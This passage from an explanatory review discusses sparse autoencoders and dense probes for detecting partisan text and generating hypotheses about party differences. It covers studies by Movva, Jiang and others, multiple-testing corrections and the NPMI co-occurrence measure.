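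Kabir then tested whether the labels of the active features reveal a statement's subject. GPT-4o-mini received only the labels and had to choose among 12 topics, such as gun control or tax policy. It could not assign any topic in 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma. Listing feature labels may therefore be a poor way to explain flagged posts, since the labels often failed to convey even the subject, let alone the slant.

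The result does not show that Llama lacks political knowledge, since Tam's dense probe identified the author's party from the same model's activations with an AUC of 0.935. If the activations contain this information but the feature labels do not show it, the more likely causes are the labels and the dictionary, which researchers trained on the base version of the model. Kabir suggests using dense probes to check the findings in future.

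The paper's strongest evidence is that Gemma began to refuse questions it had answered before when Kabir set its 71 most important political features to zero. This shows that the features affect the model's behaviour, but it is less clear that they do so because they are political. Removing 71 unrelated but equally active features might also disrupt the model, and Kabir notes that zeroing the political features sometimes made it stop following instructions altogether.

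### Features as hypotheses

Political scientists often want to know how the parties' language differs and have no need to score new texts. Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, designed a method for this purpose. It has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on document embeddings.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome, such as the speaker's party, with a method such as regression under an L1 penalty.
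3. Have a language model compare documents that activate each feature with documents that do not, and describe the difference in words.

Each description is a hypothesis, for example that speeches criticising inaction by Congress are more likely to come from one party. Movva and colleagues report that, on real datasets, their method produces about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods they compared it with, and uses a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods based on language models. They also report new findings about partisan differences in congressional speeches, which researchers had already studied closely.

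*Position* lists some of the speech excerpts behind the hypothesis about inaction. In one, the speaker says that doing nothing is the worst thing Congress can do. In two others, speakers call for an end to rhetoric and complain about kicking the can down the road. The excerpts make the same accusation in almost entirely different words, so a word count would have treated them as unrelated. But like attacks on the administration, this accusation may come from the other party after an election.

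A feature can be too unreliable for detection and still lead to a correct hypothesis. Suppose 10% of Republican speeches and 4% of Democratic ones contain an accusation of inaction, and the feature fires on 60% of those speeches and no others. It would fire on 6% of Republican speeches and 2.4% of Democratic ones. A detector built on this feature would miss 40% of the accusations, but the difference between the parties would still be visible. Once a language model had described the concept, readers could label the speeches directly and find the true rates. *Position* makes this argument in general terms and notes that researchers no longer need the feature after the labeling.

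The labeling step catches false hypotheses but not missing ones. If the dictionary has no feature for an important difference, the method never proposes that difference, and no later step reveals the omission.

Researchers can also skip the first step and use a dictionary trained on other text. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes this approach in economics and treats every feature as a hypothesis to test. Testing so many features produces false positives. With 32,768 features and the usual 5% threshold, about 1,600 would appear to differ between two identical groups. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000015. A feature that fires on only a few texts could hardly pass this threshold, so the analysis would miss rare but telling phrases.

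### Searching for unexpected patterns

Jiang and colleagues do without an outcome such as party and search for features that occur together unexpectedly. Their SAE has 65,536 features and reads texts through Llama 3.3 70B. They max-pool the features over each text and treat each one as present or absent. To measure how strongly two features go together, they use normalised pointwise mutual information:

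NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −ln p(i, j)

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of texts that contain each feature, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both. The NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only occur together. For example, if 50 of 1,000 texts discuss economics, and 10 of those 50 express conservative views but no other texts do, the NPMI is 0.65. Pairs whose labels have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", are excluded because the link between them is obvious.

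In a political test, they took ten machine-written texts that gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone and hid them among 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the planted links between economics and conservatism and between economics and the academic tone. A language model that looked for correlations in the same collection found the planted links only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

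The link between formal style and Republican authors in Tam's tweets is a pattern of the same kind. A team that searched its training data this way could have found the link before training a probe, rather than afterward through odd scores on neutral prompts. The team could then have added formal tweets by Democrats or removed the formatting.

Jiang and colleagues used the method on the training data for Tülu 3, a version of Llama. In that data, answers to maths questions with several parts often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They tested Tülu 3 with new prompts and confirmed that it had learned to use the phrase on such questions and also used it on some programming questions. The language model they used for comparison had not detected the pattern.

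Jiang and colleagues acknowledge limits to these successes. The search can only find what the dictionary contains, absorption affects the search as well as detection, and a person has to sort through many pairs to find the interesting ones. They also built the competing language-model methods themselves, and language models judged many of the results.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* argues that the mixed results of SAEs depend on whether the researcher specifies the concept in advance. In its account, SAEs' failures come in detection and steering, where the method has to act on a concept the researcher has named, and their successes come in hypothesis generation, where the method has to produce the concept. An "unknown" concept in this sense may still be familiar. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know in advance that it predicts which headlines people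 click.

Partisan text belongs partly to both groups. The label "Republican" is known, so predicting it is detection, and Tam's dense probe did better at that. The issues and habits that distinguish the parties are partly unknown, and her SAE revealed some of them, including the formal style that led to errors in her probe. A team may want to use both, scoring posts with the dense probe and using the features to help check what the probe has learned.

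The paper considers the objection that the most important problems involve known concepts. This is largely true for someone who has to flag posts today. The paper also acknowledges that the division may be too sharp and that better SAEs could become useful for detection.

A more serious weakness is that the evidence for discovery rests on weaker baselines than those in the detection studies. *Position* describes a comparison in which Movva and colleagues skipped the SAE and selected individual dimensions of the embeddings instead. A single dimension rarely has a clear meaning, so this was a weak baseline, much like the max-pooled raw activations that Kantamneni and colleagues criticised. A stronger baseline would be to fit a dense probe to the speeches, group its highest-scoring texts by similarity and have a language model describe each group. If that produced equally good hypotheses about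 the parties, the SAE would add little to discovery either.
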